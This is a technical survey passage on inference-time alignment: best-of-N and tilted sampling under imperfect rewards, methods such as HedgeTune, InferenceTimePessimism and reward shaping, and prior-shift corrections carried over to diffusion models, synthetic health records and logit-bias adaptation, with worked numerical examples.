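| Tilted, β = 1 | 59% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Tilted, β = 0.3 | 11% | 78% | 11% |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Best-of-N does best at N = 24. The tilted distribution does best at a temperature of about 0.3, but even then it does worse than best-of-24, because tilting depends on the size of the faulty reward, while best-of-N depends only on how the reward ranks the samples. Running QAlign for longer doesn't make its target more extreme. DAS uses tempering to phase in the reward, but this doesn't remove the error, because the full reward applies at the end.

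The error from a wrong class weight in a classifier doesn't grow with more computation, as the error from a wrong reward can, because the classifier calculates each class's probability once and doesn't search for the class with the largest error. If a clinic overestimates the prevalence of a disease, for example, the error in a patient's probability of having it stays the same size however long the program runs.

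Errors in the reward don't always make the outputs worse. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus an independent error, where the true reward and the error are both normal with standard deviation 1. Best-of-100 then raises the measured reward by about 3.5 and the true reward by half as much. The measured reward exaggerates the gain, but the responses keep improving as the number of samples grows. They get worse only if true quality falls as the measured reward approaches its highest values.

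### Stopping early or choosing less sharply

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The paper presents a theorem that the average true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. If the reward rises to a peak and then falls, a simple numerical search can find the best N.

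The paper states the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose measured reward is in the top 10% but not the top 1%, or in the top 0.1% but not the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of 0.73 at N = 25, 0.28 at N = 300 and 0.70 at N = 2,500, so it peaks twice. A single peak is guaranteed if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the measured reward increases, as in the example with faulty responses.

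Instead of limiting N, we can use soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random, favoring those with higher measured rewards. As 1/β increases, the average true reward under the tilted distribution changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and measured rewards, so this covariance is zero at the best temperature. In the example, this happens when poor and faulty responses are equally common, at about 11% each.

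Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best N or β from a set of responses whose true and measured rewards are both known. The true rewards might come from a stronger reward model that is too slow for regular use. HedgeTune can also tune best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-N that draws the number of candidates at random. If measured rewards are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson comes very close to the tilted distribution: at equal measured reward, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 higher.

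In a first test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the measured reward rise as the true reward fell among the top 5%. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature had a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a larger one, AlpacaRM, which stood in for the true reward. When best-of-N over-optimised, its true reward peaked and then fell, but the tuned soft version reached the same peak without falling. The unchanged base model did best when a small model's reward always conflicted with AlpacaRM's.

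### How much a wrong reward must cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do with an imperfect reward. They measure the reward's error by its average square over the base model's responses,

ε² = E_p[(r̂(x) − r*(x))²],

where r̂ is the measured reward and r* the true one. In the example, ε² = 0.001 × 2² = 0.004.

They then compare a method with some better distribution q, and describe the base model's coverage of q by

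C = E_q[q(x)/p(x)].

A low C means the base model often produces the responses we want. For example, if q is the base model restricted to its best 5% of responses, C is 20. If q is the tilted distribution, C is the factor by which unequal weights reduce the effective sample size.

These two numbers limit how wrong the reward can be on q's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_q|r̂(x) − r*(x)| ≤ √(C·ε²).

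So a reward that is accurate for typical responses may be much less accurate for the rare ones we want. Regret is the amount by which a method's average true reward falls short of q's. For every method and every C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, Huang and colleagues prove that there is a problem where the regret is at least

¼·√(C·ε²).

With C = 20 and ε² = 0.004, the bound on regret is 0.07. More computation can't reduce it, because the measured reward lacks the necessary information. The bound describes the worst case, and regret on a particular task may be smaller.

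Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

R·C/N + √(N·ε²),

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term reflects the risk that N draws include no response as good as q's, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term grows because best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by up to N. Its own value of C can therefore be as high as N, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error can be as high as √(N·ε²).

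Even with the best N, the regret of best-of-N can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the general limit is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times larger than ε. But best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the general limit if q multiplies the base model's probability by the same factor for every response that q can produce. This happens when answers are either right or wrong and q is the base model restricted to right answers.

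### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose a method that penalises C directly. It replaces the KL divergence in the usual objective with the χ²-divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 when C is calculated for the sampler's own distribution. The optimum is

q(x) = p(x)·max(0, (r̂(x) − c)/β),

where the cut-off c makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with rewards below c disappear, and above c the weight grows in proportion to the reward's distance from c. The weight in the tilted distribution grows exponentially instead. The method, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

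1. Draw N responses from the base model and compute their rewards.
2. Find the c for which the average of max(0, (r̂ − c)/β) over these responses is 1.
3. Draw up to N more responses, and accept each one whose reward is above c with probability (r̂ − c)/(R − c).
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one further draw from the base model.

In the example with faulty responses, c is about 0.01 at β = 0.2. A good response then has weight 4.95 and a faulty one 9.95, so 1% of the outputs are faulty. Tilting at β = 0.2 would give them weights of 148 and 22,026, and 42% of the outputs would be faulty. The two temperatures scale penalties on different divergences, so they aren't strictly comparable. The first method can still fail if β is too small, and at β = 0.001 it returns only faulty responses.

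With the right β, the regret is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), and no method can have a substantially better guarantee. Drawing more responses doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the number of responses, N, affects only how closely the method approaches its fixed target. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs about R/β draws, while rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can need exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 10 draws compared with about 22,000. But the right β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, so users have to tune β.

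Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, with four language models and four reward models. They generated about 20,000 responses to each problem and drew repeated samples from those responses. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, first for best-of-8,192 and then for InferenceTimePessimism. The reward models are ordered by size, from 1.4 to about 8 billion parameters.

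| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 12.1 / 12.0 | 13.1 / 12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 1.3 | 5.7 / 5.4 | 5.9 / 4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 / 4.2 | 22.5 / 25.4 | 58.3 / 57.3 | 63.7 / 53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 / 5.2 | 11.5 / 14.4 | 27.4 / 27.5 | 30.5 / 29.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made all four language models less accurate, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented this. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N did better than InferenceTimePessimism for all four, and much better for Mistral-7B. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error.

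The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They report that best-of-N performs about as well with a well-chosen N, which they suggest is because the answers are either right or wrong. Here, the method mainly protects users who don't know when to stop drawing samples. Switching to a better reward model improved accuracy far more than switching the sampling method.

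### Pooling several models

If one reward is unreliable, a second opinion may help. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, start from the distribution proportional to

p(x)^α·exp(r(x)/β).

The new exponent α sets how much to trust the base model's probabilities. With α above 1, likely responses become even more likely. SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool) extends this to any number of language models and reward models, each with its own weight. An algorithm first fits the weights on a small set of questions with known answers. SLOP then draws candidates from one language model and chooses among them as in soft best-of-N.

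A pool works best if its models make different mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino analyse questions with two possible answers, where each model's preference for the right answer is normally distributed. If each model alone is right 84% of the time (a mean equal to the standard deviation), pooling four models with independent errors raises accuracy to 98%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach 90%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

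One experiment used multiple-choice science questions with a deliberately faulty reward. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% correctly when sampling and 66.1% when always choosing its most likely answer. Combining the model and the reward, with weights fitted on 200 questions, was generally more accurate than using either alone. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, which is roughly chance level, the algorithm gave it a negative weight, which still used its information. However, each question had at most five possible answers, so the calculation was exact, as in a classifier, and the experiment doesn't test whether SLOP is robust to the reward errors that a search through thousands of responses would find.

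The second experiment pooled four small language models on GSM8K without a separate reward model. When Gemma-3-1B generated the candidates, its own accuracy was 43.7%, the strongest of several best-of-N baselines reached 59.4%, and SLOP reached 62.8% by always taking the candidate with the highest pooled value. But the pool included Phi-3.5-mini, which alone was right 81.5% of the time and received by far the largest weight. When Phi-3.5-mini generated the candidates, SLOP reached 84.3% and the strongest baseline 84.5%. Pooling therefore mainly used a stronger model to select among a weaker model's answers.

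### Reshaping the reward

Another option is to cap the reward any response can receive. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues treat alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's reply. The first player chooses a reward between 0 and a bound B, and the sampler replies with the tilted distribution for that reward. The first player aims to maximise the average of the user's original reward.

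They prove that the best choice is a threshold rule, which gives B to responses whose original reward is above the threshold and 0 to those below. The best threshold equals the average original reward of the resulting distribution, and a simple search can find it from a few samples for each prompt. Their method, Stackelberg Reward Shaping, replaces the sharp step with a smooth curve, because small errors near a sharp threshold could change the reward from 0 to B.

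The method's motivating example is a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user assigns them rewards of 1 and 2, respectively. Tilting at β = 1 raises the neutral share to 23%, while replacing the rewards with 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. With only two answers, though, lowering β to 1/3 has the same effect, so reshaping the rewards adds something new only when there are more possible answers.

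In the example with faulty responses, setting B/β = 5 gives a threshold of 0.98. Good and faulty responses then get the same reward, and 97% of outputs are good. With B/β = 10, the threshold rises to 1.92, only faulty responses exceed it, and they make up 96% of outputs. The protection against a wrong reward therefore comes from the bound, while the rest of the theory assumes that the original reward is correct.

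Wang, Lin and colleagues added the method to ARGS and controlled decoding, which reweight a language model's tokens. It raised the average reward in each of six tests with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, for instance from 3.23 to 3.33 and from 2.97 to 3.29. GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good as those from the unshaped version in 66.8% of comparisons on average. This figure is weak evidence without the number of ties, because two equally good methods would each get 67% if a third of comparisons were ties.

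### Detecting over-optimisation

The average measured reward under best-of-N can't fall as N grows, whatever the reward is. If the reward were random noise, best-of-100 would still raise it by 2.5 standard deviations without improving the responses. So an increase in the reward that a method optimises shows that the optimisation works, but is weak evidence that the responses are better.

Detecting the problem requires a measure that played no part in the selection. Wang, Lin and colleagues ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B at several temperatures. As β fell from 2 to 0.5, the average reward rose, but the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the guided response at least as good as the unguided one fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this decline. The problem did not appear at β = 2, so it is important to test a range of temperatures.

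Another check is to guide with one reward model and evaluate with a different one. Stackelberg Reward Shaping passed this test in three settings. In one, its average reward was 3.40, against 3.20 for unshaped ARGS. In another, the gain was much smaller, at −4.52 against −4.58. This small gain is hard to interpret because the two reward models, Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM, ranked 40% of response pairs differently, compared with 50% for random rankings, and chose the same best response out of ten for only 20% of prompts. Such disagreement can mean that one model is wrong or that the two reflect different preferences. Agreement doesn't prove quality either, since models trained on similar data may share errors.

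Human ratings are closer to what people want, but collecting them is slow. It takes about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%. The GPT-4 comparisons above used 300 prompts each, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. A practical compromise is to collect true ratings for a modest sample at several values of N or β, and use the value where those ratings are highest. HedgeTune and SLOP use such a sample to choose their settings, so the final check needs new ratings.

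### When the reward has to be learned

Most preference rewards come from labelled responses, which contain few examples of rare faults. If 10,000 preference pairs came from the base model in the example, only about 20 of the 20,000 responses would be faulty. At that rate, best-of-1,000 would draw one faulty response per prompt on average.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies which rewards can be learned well enough to choose a good response. It assumes that every response is either acceptable or not, and that the true reward belongs to a known class. The training data are prompts with several responses from the base model, each labelled correctly. For a new prompt, the learner has to pick an acceptable response from k candidates. If the base model produces an acceptable response with probability at least γ, then k = (1/γ)·log(2/δ)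 candidates include an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − δ/2. For γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, k is 19, rounded up.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of rewards is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. The definition uses d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and one is marked as the winner. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which some set of d pairs can have its winners marked in all 2ᵈ possible ways, with the class always containing a reward that accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. For such a set, knowing the labels for some pairs doesn't help predict the others.

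The algorithm learns to pick the acceptable response from a pair in which only one is acceptable, rather than learning the reward itself. It then compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose there are b unacceptable candidates and every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable candidate is correct. Each acceptable candidate then wins at least b times, while an unacceptable one can beat at most the other b − 1 unacceptable candidates, so the winner is acceptable.

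Comparing candidates can be much easier than learning the whole reward. Suppose that response A is always acceptable, while response B is acceptable for some prompts and not for others, without any pattern. The learner can't predict whether B is acceptable for a new prompt, but it can pick A whenever A is among the candidates. If all the candidates are B and at least one candidate is acceptable, then B is acceptable. A reward model that fits the training data perfectly might accept B for every new prompt, so best-of-N could choose B when it is unacceptable and A is available.

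In another example, responses have a fixed order, and the acceptable ones are those up to an unknown position that varies by prompt. No yes-or-no reward learned in advance can locate this position for new prompts, but choosing the earliest candidate in the order always works. A numerical reward that decreased along the order would also work, so the example doesn't rule out the numerical reward models used in practice. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether numerical rewards are enough in general.

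They also show that a cautious rule can fail. The rule accepts a response only if every reward consistent with the training data accepts it, and sometimes no candidate qualifies even though the class is learnable. This rule differs from the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues, which limits how far sampling can move from the base model.

In this theory, the number of training prompts that guarantees success also grows with the number of candidates, because more candidates form more pairs on which the learned comparison could be wrong. The number grows roughly as k²/δ times the alignment dimension. The results apply most directly to tasks where a program can check answers, such as mathematics and code. For chat models, the usual data are human choices between two responses that may differ only in degree, and Hanneke and colleagues list learning from such preferences as an open problem.

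## Do classifier corrections carry over to generators?

Changing how often a generator produces each class is the closest counterpart to correcting a classifier for prior shift. If the generator accepts a class name as input, we can draw the class from the new frequencies and generate an output of that class, without reweighting. Otherwise, a classifier has to label the finished samples, and its mistakes affect the result. We can measure the error rates of this class-based reward on labelled examples, which is rarely possible for a reward that expresses a preference.

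### Rebalancing with an imperfect classifier

Suppose 10% of a generator's images show cats and we want 50%. A classifier flags 90% of the cats and 10% of the other images. Out of 1,000 images it flags 90 of the 100 cats and 90 of the 900 others, so only half of the flagged images show cats. Among the 820 unflagged images, 10 do, or 1.2%. If we reweight the images so that half of them carry the flag, the share of cats is

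0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.012 ≈ 0.26.

The usual confusion-matrix formula doesn't reveal the problem. For a sample with 50% cats, it gives a flagged share of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%, which matches the share we see. The formula assumes prior shift, but reweighting by the flag breaks this assumption because it favours flagged images within both classes. In the reweighted sample, the classifier flags 98% of the cats and 34% of the other images, up from 90% and 10%.

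To set the right target, we use Bayes' rule to calculate from the error rates that cats make up 0.50 of flagged images and 0.012 of unflagged ones. If a share s of the reweighted sample is flagged, the share of cats is 0.50·s + 0.012·(1 − s). Getting 30% cats requires s = 0.59. Getting 50% requires discarding every unflagged image (s = 1), so reweighting by this flag can't produce more than 50% cats. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise this limit to 91% and reach 50% cats at s = 0.54.

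Even when the sample has the right share of cats, it over-represents cats that the classifier recognises easily. At s = 1, the 10% of cats that the classifier misses never appear.

### Generating the label together with the output

McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, don't need a classifier during sampling. They add the reward to each training example as an extra coordinate, 1 for success and −1 for failure, and train a diffusion model to generate the output and the reward together. Tilting with strength τ = 1/β multiplies the probability of every success by exp(τ) and that of every failure by exp(−τ). Therefore

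log-odds of success after tilting = log-odds before tilting + 2τ.

Relative probabilities among successes and among failures stay the same, as in prior shift. Raising a class from 10% to 50% takes 2τ = log 9 ≈ 2.20, the same shift as in the clinic example but in the other direction. For ten classes, McDonald and Bartlett use ten coordinates, with 1 for the requested class and −1 for the others. The codes of two classes differ in two coordinates, so tilting along the whole code shifts the log-odds by 4τ.

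The reward can be any yes-or-no function of the output. Because it is now a coordinate, it is linear in the extended space, so the shifted-input formula for linear rewards applies. At each step, the sampler adds τ to the noisy reward coordinate, runs the network on the shifted input, and uses the network's prediction unchanged. McDonald and Bartlett call this internal guidance because it changes the network's input, while other methods add a term to its prediction.

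In a shifted input, the reward coordinate can be far larger than the others, which rarely happens in ordinary noisy training data. McDonald and Bartlett therefore encode every output as a vector whose entries are each 1 or −1. These vectors all have the same Euclidean length, so the sampler can rescale a shifted input to a typical length if it adjusts the noise level to match. During training, they also stretch the reward coordinate by random amounts so that the network learns from inputs where that coordinate dominates. The method needs a network trained this way, so it can't steer an existing diffusion model.

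The training data must also contain successes. For 9×9 Sudoku, McDonald and Bartlett generated training data by filling in each row separately. This method would produce a valid grid with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁹, so they added enough valid grids to make up 5% of the data. General yes-or-no rewards can make sampling intractable, and in this case the successes were found before training.

### Testing the log-odds law

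The law gives the exact success rate at every τ, so we can check a sampler by counting successes. The smallest test used a distribution over 12 bits, where success means exactly ten are positive. The base rate was 4.4%, and the sampler followed the law at every strength. For 4×4 Sudoku, it followed the law up to a success rate of 98% and fell slightly short at higher strengths. McDonald and Bartlett also report agreement for 6×6 Sudoku, but in a separate check at the strength that should give 98%, only 917 of 1,000 grids were valid.

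For 9×9 Sudoku, the share of valid grids depended on how the network reused its own guesses. The "two-pass" version runs the network twice per step, with the first guess as an extra input to the second run. The "carry" version instead uses the guess from the previous step as the extra input. The share of valid grids levelled off near 60% with two-pass and near 90% with carry. The two-pass model's own reward coordinate still followed the law, so the model often labelled invalid grids as valid. Most failures were close to valid, with 90% of all two-pass samples within 10 of 324 bits of a valid grid.

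Tilting can also hold the given cells of a puzzle at their values. With 71 of the 81 cells given, every sample was valid and kept all the given values. With 11 given, 80% of samples met both conditions. A tilt only makes the given values more likely, so the sampler sometimes overwrites them.

On handwritten digits, the two versions ranked in the opposite order. The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the requested digit. The expected share allows for the classifier's errors. The usual confusion-matrix formula is valid here because the tilt acts on the model's own label, not the classifier's.

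| Tilt strength τ | Expected | Two-pass | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 24% | 23% | 28% |
| 0.51 | 46% | 50% | 58% |
| 0.77 | 70% | 72% | 79% |
| 1.03 | 86% | 86% | 89% |
| 1.29 | 94% | 91% | 94% |

Carry produced the requested digit too often at medium strengths. McDonald and Bartlett suspect it makes the model too confident in its early guesses.

A sampler can have the correct success rate and still produce some valid samples too often and others too rarely. The 288 valid 4×4 grids should all be equally common. In 3,000 valid samples, a sampler with exact predictions produced each grid between 4 and 21 times, which is consistent with chance. The trained network never produced one grid and produced another 25 times, and a statistical test rejected equal frequencies.

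### Rare classes that the generator draws badly

We can request a rare class as often as we like from a generator that takes class names, but the images may be poor. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (*Class-Balancing Diffusion Models*, 2023) trained a diffusion model on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had about 100 times as many images as the rarest. The model's images of rare classes were often unrecognisable or very similar to training images.

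Qin and colleagues draw a parallel with logit adjustment and start from a correction to each denoising step. With p′ for balanced classes, it is

p′(xᵢ₋₁ | xᵢ, y) = p(xᵢ₋₁ | xᵢ, y) · [p(xᵢ₋₁) / p′(xᵢ₋₁)] · [p′(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ)].

If the model's probabilities were exact, it would need no correction. Once the class y is given, each step depends only on what images of that class look like, which prior shift doesn't change. The step without a class, p(xᵢ₋₁ | xᵢ), does change with the class frequencies, by exactly the factor that cancels the two ratios, but the derivation assumes that it stays the same.

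Qin and colleagues consider the correction impossible to apply during sampling, because it contains the unknown density of the real data. They turn it into a training penalty instead. To do so, they drop the second ratio and invert the first, by analogy with the version of logit adjustment that works during training. The resulting penalty is proportional to

‖ε̂(xᵢ, y) − ε̂(xᵢ, y′)‖²,

where ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise and y′ is a randomly drawn class. This pulls the predictions for different classes together, so rare classes can borrow features from common ones. Logit adjustment moves the boundaries between classes, so the two methods have little in common beyond their motivation.

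The penalty improved the images. On the unbalanced data, the Fréchet inception distance from real images fell from 7.38 to 6.26. Showing the network rare classes more often during training, a common remedy for classifiers, raised it to 10.50. But the penalty also lowered the distance on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-100, from 3.11 to 2.72. No class is rare there, so at least part of the benefit must come from sharing features between classes and not from correcting their frequencies.

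Qin and colleagues also used the generated images to train classifiers. A classifier trained only on the unbalanced data recognised 39% of the test images in an average class (its average recall). Adding 50,000 images from the ordinary diffusion model raised this to 44%, and adding the same number from the model with the penalty instead raised it to 47%. Training on the full balanced dataset gave 67%, so most of the gap remained.

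### One correction per diagnosis

Synthetic health records need frequencies for thousands of possible diagnoses, and these differ between hospitals. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPCLA*, generate a patient's record one visit at a time. At each visit, the model gives every diagnosis code its own probability of appearing, based on the patient's earlier visits. To imitate another hospital, the sampler adds

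log(π′/(1 − π′)) − log(π/(1 − π))

to the log-odds of each code, where π is the code's frequency in the training data and π′ its frequency at the other hospital. This is prior-shift correction with two classes, "present" and "absent". It is exact for a single visit if the histories of patients with the code look the same in both hospitals, and likewise for patients without it.

These conditions generally can't hold at every visit of a generated record. Suppose a code appears in 10% of visits. After a visit with the code, its probability at the next visit is 55%, and after a visit without it, 5%. The target is 20%, so the correction multiplies the odds by 2.25. At the first visit, the probability rises from 10% to 20%, as intended. At the second, the two conditional probabilities become 73% and 10.6%, and the code appears in

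0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.106 ≈ 23%

of records. The correction would be exact at the second visit if 15% of first visits contained the code, but the first correction has already raised that share to 20%. Later visits keep adding to the excess, and the frequency eventually settles at 28%. The size of the error depends on how strongly visits depend on each other. If they were independent, the frequency would stay at 20%.

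To test the correction, Cui and colleagues trained the generator on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, and adjusted it to the code frequencies of another collection, MIMIC-III. They then trained a diagnosis classifier on the synthetic records and tested it on real ones from MIMIC-III. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.865, compared with 0.836 for a classifier trained on records from the best of four other generators. The comparison doesn't include the same generator without the correction, so the improvement may come from the generator itself.

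The generator also uses the code frequencies during training, which starts with a large bias in favour of rare codes and gradually reduces it to zero. In a test on MIMIC-III, a model trained with a fixed bias that was removed only at generation did so badly on rare codes that two of the three measures for them couldn't be computed. The generator trained with the gradual reduction did better on all three measures than a version that kept its fixed bias during generation.

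### One bias for every token

A language model's vocabulary is also a fixed list, and many interfaces let users add a constant to each token's logit. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learn one constant per token and add the same constants at every position. This is logit adjustment with tokens as classes, except that a reward determines the constants.

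The exact correction for a token is v/β, where v is the soft value of the text with that token added. This correction usually depends on the preceding text. The token "4" should become more likely after "2 + 2 =" and less likely after "3 + 3 =", but a fixed vector applies the same correction in both cases. The vector gives exactly the tilted distribution if the corrections at different positions differ only by a constant shared by all tokens, because normalization cancels that constant. This holds, for example, if the base model draws tokens independently and the reward is a sum of one fixed number per token.

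To estimate the vector, Cohen and colleagues generate responses with the base model. Each time a token appears, they divide exp(r/β) by the probability the model gave the token at that point. They average these values for each token and take the logarithm. The method needs token probabilities as well as text, but no gradients. The estimates for rare tokens are noisy because they depend heavily on a few appearances, so Cohen and colleagues add a small constant before taking the logarithm.

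They also prove a bound for cases where the fixed vector is only approximately right. If the reward lies between 0 and R, the average reward rises above the base model's by at least

(V/R)·(1 − exp(−R/β)) − R·ε·√(T/8).

V is the variance of the reward among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and T is the number of tokens in a response. Apart from a constant, the fixed vector differs from the exact correction by at most ε at any point in the text. The first term is a guaranteed gain from exact tilting, and the second is the largest possible loss from using the fixed vector.

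In practice, the bound guarantees very little. If answers are either right or wrong, R is 1 and V is at most 0.25. With β = 1 and 1,000 tokens, the first term is at most 0.158, so ε would have to be below 0.014 to guarantee any improvement. ε combines the errors for about 128,000 tokens, and it must stay below this limit after every possible beginning of a response. The bound also doesn't cover the main experiment, where the reward was 0 for a right answer and minus infinity for a wrong one.

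The measured gains were small. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the vector raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 30.3% to 33.1%, each with a margin of error of 1.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so this was a rise from 10 right answers to 13. A version with only 32 constants, each shared by a group of similar tokens, stayed close to the base model. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning did better than the vector.

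With a reward for short responses, the vector reduced Llama's average response length on MATH from 941 to 864 tokens, while fine-tuning reduced it to 466. For Qwen3-4B, the vector made almost no difference (1,018.1 tokens before and 1,017.6 after).

The tokens that the accuracy vector favours suggest that it works by reinforcing habits that are useful in almost any solution. It makes mathematical formatting, digits and an end-of-response marker more likely, and makes restating the question or drifting into a tutorial less likely. It can't supply the reasoning that a particular problem needs.

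### A constant that doesn't cancel

Adding the same constant to all of a classifier's logits does not change its predictions, but doing so in a masked diffusion model can affect when a token appears. *VGAS* (Kim, 2026) analyses this problem for methods that steer such models with a reward.

At each step, the model reveals a masked position with probability a, which comes from a fixed schedule. A steering method can tilt the token probabilities before this step, in which case a constant added to every token cancels as usual. Or it can tilt the whole step, including the option of leaving the position masked. The probability of revealing the position then becomes

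a·Z / (1 − a + a·Z),

where Z is the average of the tokens' weights under the network's probabilities. Adding a constant c to the logarithm of every token's weight multiplies Z by exp(c), but doesn't change the weight for staying masked.

Suppose a = 0.1 and Z = 1. Adding log 9 to every token raises the probability of revealing the position from 10% to 50%, and subtracting log 9 lowers it to 1.2%. If the constant is log 9 at one position and zero at another, the position with log 9 will probably be revealed earlier. The network predicts the remaining tokens from those already revealed, so a different order can lead to different text.

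Kim points out that a correction to the logits is defined only up to a constant, which different derivations choose differently. The exact soft values avoid this ambiguity because the value of leaving a position masked already averages over the tokens that could fill it. Z is therefore 1 relative to staying masked, and the schedule stays the same. For this reason, Kim's method, VGAS, tilts the token probabilities and leaves the schedule unchanged.

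VGAS also resamples particles according to how much each step raised their estimated reward. A constant added to every particle's value cancels out, but the scale of the differences affects the resampling. In Kim's three benchmarks, the spread of these differences shrank by a factor of 3.7 to 27.7 during generation. VGAS therefore divides the differences by their current spread to keep the selection about equally strong throughout.

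The method uses the reward twice, first to tilt the token probabilities and then to select particles, and doesn't correct for the first use with importance weights. With a fixed resampling temperature, the two tilts approximately add up, so the samples follow a tilted distribution with a lower temperature than either tilt alone would give. With the changing temperature, the target depends on the path that led to each output as well as its final reward.

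On DNA enhancers, VGAS reached a median predicted activity of 7.33 using the reward's gradient and 6.96 using only its values. In the same tests, SVDD reached 5.30 and a fine-tuned model reached 5.61. Adding a less noisy gradient estimate to a method that already tilted the token probabilities raised activity from 6.21 to 6.35. Resampling then raised it to 6.84, and the changing temperature raised it to 7.33. All these versions tilt the tokens in the same place, so the figures don't show how much harm an arbitrary constant would do.
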